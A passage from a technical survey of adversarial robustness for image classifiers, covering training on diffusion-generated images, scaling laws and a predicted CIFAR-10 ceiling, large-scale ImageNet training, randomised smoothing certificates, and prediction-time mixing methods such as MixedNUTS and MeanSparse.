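With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting no longer occurs. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains from adding more images to the network's limited size, but the length of training is probably another reason. At 35,000 generated images per epoch, a 400-epoch run draws only 14 million, so most of a set of 50 million goes unused. When they trained on 20 million images for 2,400 epochs instead of 400, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

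The best mixture depends on the generator. With 1 million EDM images, 30% real images worked best, and with 5 million, 20% was slightly better than 30%. Gowal and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 on generated images alone. It reached 58.43% with DDPM images, about four points more than with the real images alone, but only 43.34% with images from BigGAN, a different type of generator.

Other kinds of augmentation help less when the training set includes generated images. CutMix had added about three points on real images, but when Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with 1 million DDPM images, it raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 only from 63.58% to 64.20%. In Wang and colleagues' tests with EDM images, it lowered accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%.

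### How 50,000 images can yield more

A generator trained on CIFAR-10 gets all its information about cats and trucks from the 50,000 training images, so it is not obvious why its images should help a classifier that already has those 50,000.

Generated images cannot get around the limit that Schmidt and colleagues proved. Their lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including one that generates images from a training set and then learns from them. In the Gaussian problem, the method would gain nothing. A generator would estimate the class average from the available examples and produce new examples around that estimate, and the classifier would learn the same estimate with the same errors. The gain on photographs implies that ordinary adversarial training had not made full use of the 50,000 images. A diffusion model has to learn what whole images look like, not just their labels, which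 probably lets it extract more from the same data.

Results on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures, suggest that new photographs still matter. Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40% with images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.30% with images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. The second generator had learned from many more photographs, and the classifier gained some of that information by training on its images.

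#### Denser coverage

Gowal and colleagues argue that useful images must be varied and must complement the training set. To measure this, they pooled 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 images produced by one method, then used Inception's activations to find each produced image's nearest neighbour. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would come from each group. Ordinary augmentation produces images close to the originals. For images blended by mixup, 90% of the neighbours were training images and 4% were test images.

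| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour is a training / test / generated image | Robust accuracy (WRN-28-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 0.1% / 0.2% / 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 12.0% / 12.1% / 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 15.0% / 14.8% / 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.1% / 27.2% / 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.3% / 29.2% / 41.5% | 60.73% |

DDPM came closest to the ideal and gave the most robust classifier, even though StyleGAN2 had a better FID. DDPM images were about as likely to lie near a test image as near a training image, so they fill some of the space between the photographs in the training set. When the images are more varied, the boxes of permitted changes used in training are more likely to lie near images the network later has to classify. Gowal and colleagues caution that distance between Inception activations is an inaccurate measure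 of similarity.

For the Gaussian fit in the table, a very simple generator, Gowal and colleagues calculated the mean and covariance of each class's training images in a compressed form, then sampled new images from the matching Gaussian distribution. The new images are very blurry, but mixing them with 80% real images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. This surprising result deserves some caution because the training runs without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points and 80% was the best of several mixtures.

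To explain it, they proved that a network of unlimited size could become as robust as one trained on the true distribution of images under three conditions: the classifier that supplies the labels is right on all realistic images, the generator never produces adversarial examples for that classifier, and the generator has some chance of producing every kind of realistic image. The generator does not have to be accurate, but a poor one might produce realistic images so rarely that training would never benefit, and the proof does not establish how many images a real network would need. For networks of limited size, their theory instead requires the generator's distribution to match the true one.

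The labels do not have to be perfect either. In their experiments, a WRN-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy with labels from a classifier that was right on only 74.47% of test images.

#### Less overfitting

Generated images also make the training set harder to memorise. Without them, Wang and colleagues' network ended training with robust accuracy almost 60 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. As they added generated images, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose.

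Preventing the late decline that Rice and colleagues discovered accounts for only part of the benefit of generated images. Early stopping also avoids that decline, but it leaves a WRN-28-10 at 54.37%, nine points below the result with 1 million generated images. The rest of the gain comes from the model continuing to improve for longer. Its best epoch was 91 of 400 without generated images and 394 with 1 million.

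#### Easier examples

Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Filtering the images by a classifier's score should make them even easier to classify. A network may learn more from a clear, correctly labelled picture of a cat than from an ambiguous photograph that it can only memorise. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks trained on generated images can classify using fewer independent feature directions.

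Wang and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that some generated images help because they are hard to classify robustly. Their evidence is that training accuracy falls, but it could also fall because the network has more images to fit. Gowal and colleagues' results with BigGAN are evidence against the idea that generated images help mainly because they are easy to classify. A network trained only on BigGAN images was about 52 points more accurate under attack on new BigGAN images than on CIFAR-10 test images. With DDPM, the gap was about 6 points. BigGAN's images were easier, probably because they were less varied, but they were much less useful for training.

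### Is image quality the main factor?

Most researchers have credited the success of generated images to their quality. In 2026, Huang and colleagues suggested that quality might not be the most important factor, but they left testing this to future work.

The published results partly support them. StyleGAN2 had a lower (better) FID than DDPM but produced a less robust classifier. In Wang and colleagues' tests, class-conditional images generated in 10 steps had an FID of 2.48 and led to 62.81% robust accuracy, while unconditional images generated in 20 steps had a better FID of 1.96 but led to 62.45%. The conditional generator may have supplied more accurate labels or a better balance of images within each class, neither of which FID measures directly.

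With 1 million generated images, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained on EDM images, was 2.6 points more robust than Rebuffi and colleagues', trained on DDPM images. About a third of that improvement came from using class labels in the generator, since EDM images generated without class labels gave 0.9 points less robustness than class-conditional ones. Differences in the training settings may explain some of the rest.

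Image quality still matters when it is poor. Training on the 5-step images lowered accuracy by more than five points, and in another test, better sampling methods lowered the FID from 10.06 to 2.98 and raised robust accuracy from 60.53% to 61.46%. The evidence fits a threshold better than a steady relationship. Once images are reasonably realistic, variety and correct labels seem to matter at least as much as further reductions in FID.

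A better way to choose images could improve robustness more than a better generator. Sehwag and colleagues proposed a measure of how close generated images are to real ones. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two apart and recorded how quickly its success fell as they allowed larger perturbations of the images. This measure correctly predicted which generators would give the most robust classifiers. Selecting individual images by a related score improved robustness further.

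Selection has since become an active topic in ordinary image classification. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) notes that training indiscriminately on generated images can make a classifier worse, because the images contain artefacts and differ as a group from real ones. Most earlier remedies changed the generator, for example by fine-tuning it on the target dataset or conditioning it on real pictures. Adversarial training seems more tolerant, since Wang and colleagues got their best results without a filter. But they filtered only sets of 1 million images and did not compare filtered and unfiltered sets of the same size, so their results do not show whether a good filter would let a network reach 67% with far fewer than 20 million images.

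## Larger networks, more computation and the predicted ceiling

Once generated images remove most of the overfitting, network size and computation become the main limits on robustness. Researchers have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to almost 74% by increasing both, and have estimated how much further this approach can raise it.

### What a larger network adds

RobustBench lists some training methods at several network sizes, which helps to separate the effect of size from that of the method.

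| Training method | Smaller network | Larger network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AT, no generated images | WRN-34-10: 56.26% | WRN-70-16: 57.61% | 1.35 points |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 1 million generated images | WRN-28-10: 60.73% | WRN-70-16: 64.20% | 3.47 points |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 1 million generated images | WRN-70-16: 64.20% | WRN-106-16: 64.58% | 0.38 points |
| Gowal and colleagues, 100 million generated images | WRN-28-10: 63.38% | WRN-70-16: 66.10% | 2.72 points |

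A larger network helps more when it has more images to learn from. With generated images, the WRN-70-16 gained about three points over a much smaller network, but it gained less than half that without them. The returns also shrink with size, since increasing the WRN-70-16's depth by half added only 0.38 points.

### Activation functions and redesigned networks

Gowal and colleagues gained about a point by replacing ReLU with Swish, also called SiLU:

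Swish(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

ReLU and Swish are almost the same for large inputs, but near zero the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 while the slope of Swish changes gradually. The training attack and the weight updates both follow gradients, so a gradient without sudden jumps probably makes both more effective. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) cites a similar benefit on ImageNet from GELU, another smooth function.

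Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) redesigned the WideResNet in *Robust Principles*. RobustBench lists their version of the WRN-70-16 at 71.07% and the original at 70.69%, both trained on 50 million generated images. This gain of 0.38 points at one budget is weak evidence for a better design. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, the two networks were equally accurate under a smaller ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and the new design was about a point worse under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

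Vision transformers have recently overtaken WideResNets on CIFAR-10. In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that vision transformers hardly worked on the dataset, and XCiT-L12, the best of an earlier family of transformers on RobustBench, has only 57.58% robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-B/2, which divides each picture into 256 patches of 2 × 2 pixels, on 50 million generated images. According to Huang and colleagues, it reached 71.31% robust accuracy and 94.35% clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about a percentage point higher than that of the WRN-70-16 trained on as many images for as many epochs. Under the ℓ2 budget, it led the WRN-70-16 by 2.2 points.

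The transformer seems to need both many images and long training. With 20 million images and 500 epochs, a ViT-B/2 was 0.9 points less robust than a WRN-28-10 trained on the same number of images for 2,400 epochs. But the best of these designs gained less than a point over the WRN-70-16 under the usual budget. Changes in the amount of computation, and in how researchers use it, have produced larger gains.

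### A formula for the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether too little computation was the only reason robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still so low. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on images from seven generator settings. Five used EDM with 5 to 20 denoising steps. The other two used PFGM++, a related generator, and Discriminator Guidance (DG), which uses a second network to correct a diffusion model. The FID ranged from 35.54 for 5-step EDM to 1.65 for DG.

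Each network trained on between 5 million and 100 million images from a single setting. This gave 233 combinations of network and dataset, and the experiments took more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total. Nearly every image appeared only once in a run, so the results measure the value of new images rather than repeated ones. The training recipe was otherwise close to that of Wang, Pang and colleagues, whose WRN-70-16 had set the previous record.

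They then fitted a formula for the test loss L of a network with N weights that has trained on D images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the images:

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

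The other fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. A higher FID raises the remaining loss E′. It also lowers B′, because adding more images helps less when their quality is poor.

The loss here is the TRADES loss under a 40-step PGD attack. A straight line converts it to robust accuracy under the same attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

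The table applies these formulas to a network the size of the WRN-70-16, and then to larger networks and datasets.

| Weights | Images | FID | Loss | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.06 + 0.11 + 0.56 = 0.73 | 71% |
| 2.67 billion | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.04 + 0.11 + 0.56 = 0.71 | 73% |
| 267 million | 1 billion | 1.65 | 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.69 | 74% |
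| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

Making either the network or the dataset ten times larger raises accuracy by only two or three points, because most of the loss comes from E′, the term that neither change reduces.

The formula accurately predicted the losses for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It fitted the results with 5-step EDM images poorly, so they also developed a more complicated formula for those. They excluded small networks trained on many good images from both fits, because these networks could not make use of so much data. Including them barely changed the constants of the simpler formula.

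### Smaller networks, more images

A training run takes roughly 7,822 · N · D operations. For language models, the usual estimate is 6 · N · D, where D counts word fragments. The constant is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because every update includes a 10-step attack.

With a fixed amount of computation, a network twice as large can train on only half as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to find the network size and number of images that give the lowest loss. As the amount of computation C grows, the best network size grows in proportion to C^0.48 and the best number of images in proportion to C^0.52. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 3 times as large and trains on about 3.3 times as many images.

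A simpler method, which picks the lowest loss at each budget from the training curves, gave slightly more weight to network size, with exponents of 0.56 and 0.43 for PFGM++ images. For the very poor 5-step images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27. Adding more images of such poor quality helps little, so a larger network is a better use of computation.

All of Bartoldson and colleagues' methods indicated that the previous record-holder, a WRN-70-16, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. It had 267 million weights and processed 100 million images during training. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights, which could therefore process more than three times as many images. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 percentage points more than the larger one, and needs less than a third of the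 computation to classify an image.

This result is useful even to someone who isn't trying to set a record. According to the formula, a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training computation, and it needs less computation to run.

With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights to 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Training used 500 million images, counting repeats, which is equivalent to 10,000 ordinary epochs. About 300 million of these images were distinct, with 100 million generated by each of EDM, PFGM++ and DG. The EDM and DG images were used about one and a half times each, and the PFGM++ images about twice. RobustBench lists 300 million for this network because it counts only distinct generated images.

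The program also mixed in one real image for every seven generated ones, so each of the 50,000 photographs appeared about 1,250 times. Another network trained on 300 million generated images, each used once, and still reached 71.7% without any photographs in its training data, although the image generators had learned from the photographs.

The 73.71% network was still first in the leaderboard's copy from April 2026, almost two years after its publication.

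### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues concluded from the formula that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the network and the dataset become. This figure assumes generated images with an FID of zero (last row of the table). The best generator they tested had an FID of 1.65, for which the formula gives a ceiling of about 84%. The remaining six points or so come from extrapolating beyond the data the formula was fitted to.

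The exact ceiling also depends on the formula. With the more complicated version, the loss remaining at an FID of zero is 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the ceiling is about 87%. Both versions measure image quality only by FID, which is an unreliable guide to how much generated images help. A generator with more varied images or more accurate labels might change the ceiling without changing the FID.

Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90% and estimated that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as much.

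The estimate of the computation needed to match human accuracy is uncertain because predicted accuracy rises so slowly near the ceiling. Increasing the computation from 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ operations adds only about 1.3 points, so an error of one point in the estimate of human accuracy could change the required computation by a factor of several hundred. Any value in that range is still far more computation than anyone could use on a dataset of tiny pictures. The estimate also assumes today's WideResNets and training recipe, and a more efficient method would lower it.

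Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues had also fitted scaling laws to adversarial training in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Their study was smaller and did not include image quality in its formulas. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) summarises both studies as concluding that scale alone is not a full solution for vision. Bhavya Kailkhura co-wrote both studies, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

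### Images that people misread too

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They marked each answer as low or high confidence and later classified the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also classified the attacked images.

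On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371, which the network had classified correctly. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% over the whole test set. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the 2,629 images, which gives 85.31% overall on the same assumption.

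They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In about 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

These images are evidence that changes within the usual budget of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a picture shows, at least when the attacked network is highly robust. The budget is supposed to be too small for that. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with changes that look like noise. Most such changes don't fool a robust network, so the attack has to alter shapes and textures that people also use to recognize objects. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments on larger photographs in which attacks on robust networks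 fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

The same thing can happen during training. In one of their examples, the 10-step training attack turned a horse into something people might take for a dog, while its label remained "horse". Training on such an image teaches the network a wrong answer.

The human study is too small to firmly establish the 90% figure. All three raters belonged to the research team and knew the dataset. They also misclassified more than one in ten of the unaltered versions, so perhaps a third of the gap between 90.46% and 100% comes from pictures that are hard to recognise even without an attack.

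Other weaknesses make the human estimate too high. People saw only images designed to fool the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack aimed at human vision might fool people more often. The estimate also assumes perfect accuracy on the other 7,371 images, which nobody checked. The close match between the human estimate and the formula's ceiling may therefore be partly a coincidence.

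Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. But they looked for invalid images only among those the network misclassified, so removing them could only raise its score. The set of invalid images also depends on the network, because AutoAttack would change the images differently for a different one. A fair benchmark would need people to check each network's attacked images, or an attack that preserves what the picture shows.

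### Training choices on ImageNet

The 90% ceiling applies to CIFAR-10 and to WideResNets. Researchers working on ImageNet use newer network designs, usually with a budget of 4/255.

Singh and colleagues measured how much of a network's robustness on ImageNet comes from its design and how much from its training. ConvNeXt and vision transformers normally begin by cutting the image into separate square patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a convolutional stem, a few layers that shrink the image gradually, and changed the training in three stages. The table gives robust accuracy for two small networks, with each row adding a change to the row above.

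| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Initial weights from ordinary training | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy data augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

By the last row, the stem had added about one point for ConvNeXt and four for the transformer, while the training changes together had added 11 to 14 points. Starting from an ordinarily trained network also made heavy augmentation possible, since training a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights failed. The stem helped more against attacks that the networks had not trained on. Under an ℓ2 attack, it raised the final ConvNeXt's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%.

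Differences in training make it hard to compare designs across papers. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 47.42% for Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, and 43.04% for ViT-B/16. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 56.2% and 53.5% for the same two designs under other training programs. The gap between programs is about ten points, more than twice the gap between designs.

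### A billion photographs

Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether adversarial training improves with far more real photographs. Their method, AdvXL, saves computation by dividing training into two stages. The long first stage shrinks each image to 112 × 112 pixels or smaller and uses an attack of one or two steps. The much shorter second stage uses images of 224 × 224 pixels and a three-step attack.

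With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, using small images in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. A three-step attack in the first stage gave the same 52.5% as a one-step attack. Without the second stage, the network reached only 39.3%.

Photographs from the web come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with descriptions, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The text encoder's weights stay fixed while the image network learns to match each attacked image to its own caption rather than to the other captions in the batch.

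The table shows how robust accuracy changed with the network, dataset and length of training. Each larger dataset was added to ImageNet.

| Network | Added dataset | Images seen in the first stage | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 256 million | 56.1% |
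| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

As on CIFAR-10, a larger network needs more images. Replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet alone but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. Adding new photographs without training longer also raised ViT-L from 54.7% to 56.1%. The best design also depended on the amount of data. A ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 1.7 points on ImageNet alone, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 beat a ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points.

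Wang, Li and colleagues' largest network, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. The previous best accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.6%, and the new network took about twelve times as much computation. The group saw no sign of the gains levelling off, even after 5.12 billion images.

AdvXL's ImageNet results do not contradict the predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10, because the perturbation budget on ImageNet is only half as large and the images contain far more detail. But AdvXL could draw on more than a billion photographs, while the CIFAR-10 generators had only 50,000 to learn from. The ImageNet results suggest that real photographs can still bring large gains when a suitable source is available for the dataset.

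More recent work on ImageNet has used much less data. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 56.42% with a ConvNeXt-B by combining a pretrained network, 4 million generated images and alignment with diffusion features. Singh and colleagues had already reached 56.3% in 2023 with a ConvNeXt-B that had a convolutional stem, using only ImageNet photographs.

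## Smoothing and mixing at prediction time

The networks described so far classify each image in a single pass, but other methods add a step at prediction time. Some classify many noisy copies of the image, others combine the network's answer with that of a second network, and others alter the values inside the network. Most of these methods start from an adversarially trained network. Randomised smoothing does not need one, but it works better with one.

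### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. The program makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and lets f label each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + noise) = c )

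If an attacker moves the image slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new images still look much alike, so the attack can change only a limited share of the votes. Suppose f gives the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1. With σ = 0.5 and these two probabilities, the certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the radius would be only 0.13.

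The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose decision boundary is at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, the boundary lies 0.64 from the image. A change of 0.5 toward the boundary lowers the leading class's share of the vote from 90% to 61%, and one of 0.64 lowers it to exactly half. Any other classifier with the same vote does at least as well, so the proof works for a network of any size or design. The formula is also the best possible, since the linear classifier fails beyond the radius.

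The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, more than 40 times the radius in the example. A network trained only on clean images may misclassify these noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. It labels 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. It uses one minus this bound as the value of p_B, and abstains if the bound is one half or less. A certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the program cannot certify more than about 3.8σ, and with 100 copies the limit is about 1.5σ.

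### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Training on noisy images prepares f for random changes, but not for changes that an attacker has chosen. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore attacked the smoothed classifier during training. For each image, their program:

1. draws m samples of Gaussian noise, with m between 1 and 8;
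2. searches within an ℓ2 budget for the image x′ that gives the highest loss, using the average prediction over the m noisy copies;
3. adds the same m noise samples to the attacked image and trains the network on the results.

With F for the network's probabilities and y for the correct class, the attack maximises

−log [ (1/m) · Σᵢ F(x′ + noiseᵢ)_y ]

The order of the average and the logarithm matters. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that took the logarithm for each copy before averaging, and found it ineffective. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. If the attack takes the logarithms first, a small drop in probability on the second copy raises the loss nine times as much as the same drop on the first, so the attack concentrates on a copy that f already mislabels. If it averages first, both drops count equally, and the attack lowers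 the smoothed classifier's overall probability for the correct class.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at the given radius. The last column shows results with the addition of pre-training on ImageNet and the 500,000 extra photographs that Carmon and colleagues collected.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | Adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) | With pre-training and extra photographs |
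|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. Each figure is for the best classifier at that radius, so no single network reaches all of them. The gains are large and come from a better base classifier, since Salman and colleagues used the same certification procedure as Cohen and colleagues. Adversarially training f in the ordinary way and then smoothing it gave lower certified accuracy at every radius, because that training does not prepare f for noisy copies.

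### What a certificate adds, and its cost

A certificate guarantees that no perturbation within its radius, even one from a future attack, will change the predicted label. A test with AutoAttack cannot guarantee this. A certificate also works for an image whose correct label is unknown, although it then guarantees only that the predicted label will not change, not that it is correct. RobustBench excludes smoothed classifiers because their output is random. However, the usual doubts about random defences do not apply to a certificate, since it does not depend on an attack failing.

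Certification is slow. On a graphics card of the time, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies reduced the abstention rate to 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain more often with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which brings the vote close to a tie.

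Accuracy also falls, because a larger radius needs more noise. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy. Their best for a radius of 3.0 used four times as much noise and had 44% clean accuracy, and it could certify only 12% of images at that radius.

Certified accuracy is well below the accuracy networks reach under attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 63% of images, whereas Wang, Pang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 later reached 84.97% under AutoAttack. Part of this gap comes from the later network's training on generated images, so requiring a proof lowers accuracy by less than the full gap.

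The certificates are weaker under the usual ℓ∞ budget. A perturbation of 8/255 in every colour value has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, and at a radius of 1.75 Salman and colleagues certified only about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. Smoothing works better at smaller budgets. At 2/255, they certified 68.2% of images with a classifier whose clean accuracy was 86.2%.

### Mixing a robust network with an accurate one

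Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary ones do. Bai (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mixed the probabilities of a robust network and an ordinary, more accurate one. Despite its name, adaptive smoothing mixes two networks instead of taking a vote over noisy copies. For a fixed weight α, the mixed probability of each class is

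p_mix = (1 − α) · p_accurate + α · p_robust

An attacker can easily fool the accurate network, so the mixture is useful only if the robust network can overrule it under attack. In the worst case, the accurate network gives all its probability to one wrong class. The mixture still chooses the correct class if the robust network's probability for it exceeds its probability for every other class by more than

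(1 − α) / α

At α = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. At α = 0.5 it is 1, which no network can exceed, so the robust network needs more than half the weight.

This helps because robust networks are usually more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose α is 0.8 and the robust network misclassifies a clean picture of a dog, giving "cat" a probability of 0.45 and "dog" 0.35. If the accurate network gives "dog" a probability of 1, the mixture gives "dog" 0.48 and "cat" 0.36, which corrects the mistake. Now suppose an attack on another picture of a dog makes the accurate network give "cat" a probability of 1, but the robust network still gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.2. The mixture again gives "dog" 0.48 and "cat" 0.36, so the attack fails.

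In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) increased this difference in confidence without further training. They set the accurate network's probability to 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the others. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the required lead already allows for such certainty. They then transformed the robust network's scores, shrinking small ones towards zero and raising large ones to a power. This increases the top class's lead when it is large and reduces it when it is small.

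The transformation has three adjustable numbers. A search chooses them and α to minimize how many of the robust network's mistakes on clean images meet the required lead, while ensuring that 98.5% of its correct predictions under attack do. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, not counting the time to attack the robust network on a sample of images.

The table gives RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first row for each dataset shows the robust network that MixedNUTS used.

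| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust network alone | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained almost eight points of clean accuracy and lost less than one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.4 points of robust accuracy. The gain was smaller because the robust network was already accurate on clean images. Adaptive smoothing lost more robustness on both datasets and also requires training a third network to help with the mixing.

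Setting the accurate network's probabilities to 0 and 1 makes its gradient useless, so Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to get around this. Their version lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.08% to 69.71%. They were testing their own design, but the required lead gives some independent reason to trust the result, because an attacker must still reduce the robust network's confidence to succeed. The mixture needs at least about 25% more computation per image than the robust network alone.

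### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, tried to make a trained network more robust by removing small variations inside it. They insert an operator before each activation function. For each channel, which holds the outputs of one filter, a program measures the mean μ and standard deviation s over the training set. The operator then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

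output = μ if |input − μ| ≤ α · s, and the unchanged input otherwise

If a channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and α is 0.25, every value from 0.5 to 1.5 becomes 1. Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean are common, so they carry little information about the image, but an attacker can use small changes in them. The network's weights stay the same, and measuring the channels takes less than two minutes on CIFAR-10. The operator does not usefully protect an ordinarily trained network, whose accuracy at a budget of 4/255 stays close to zero.

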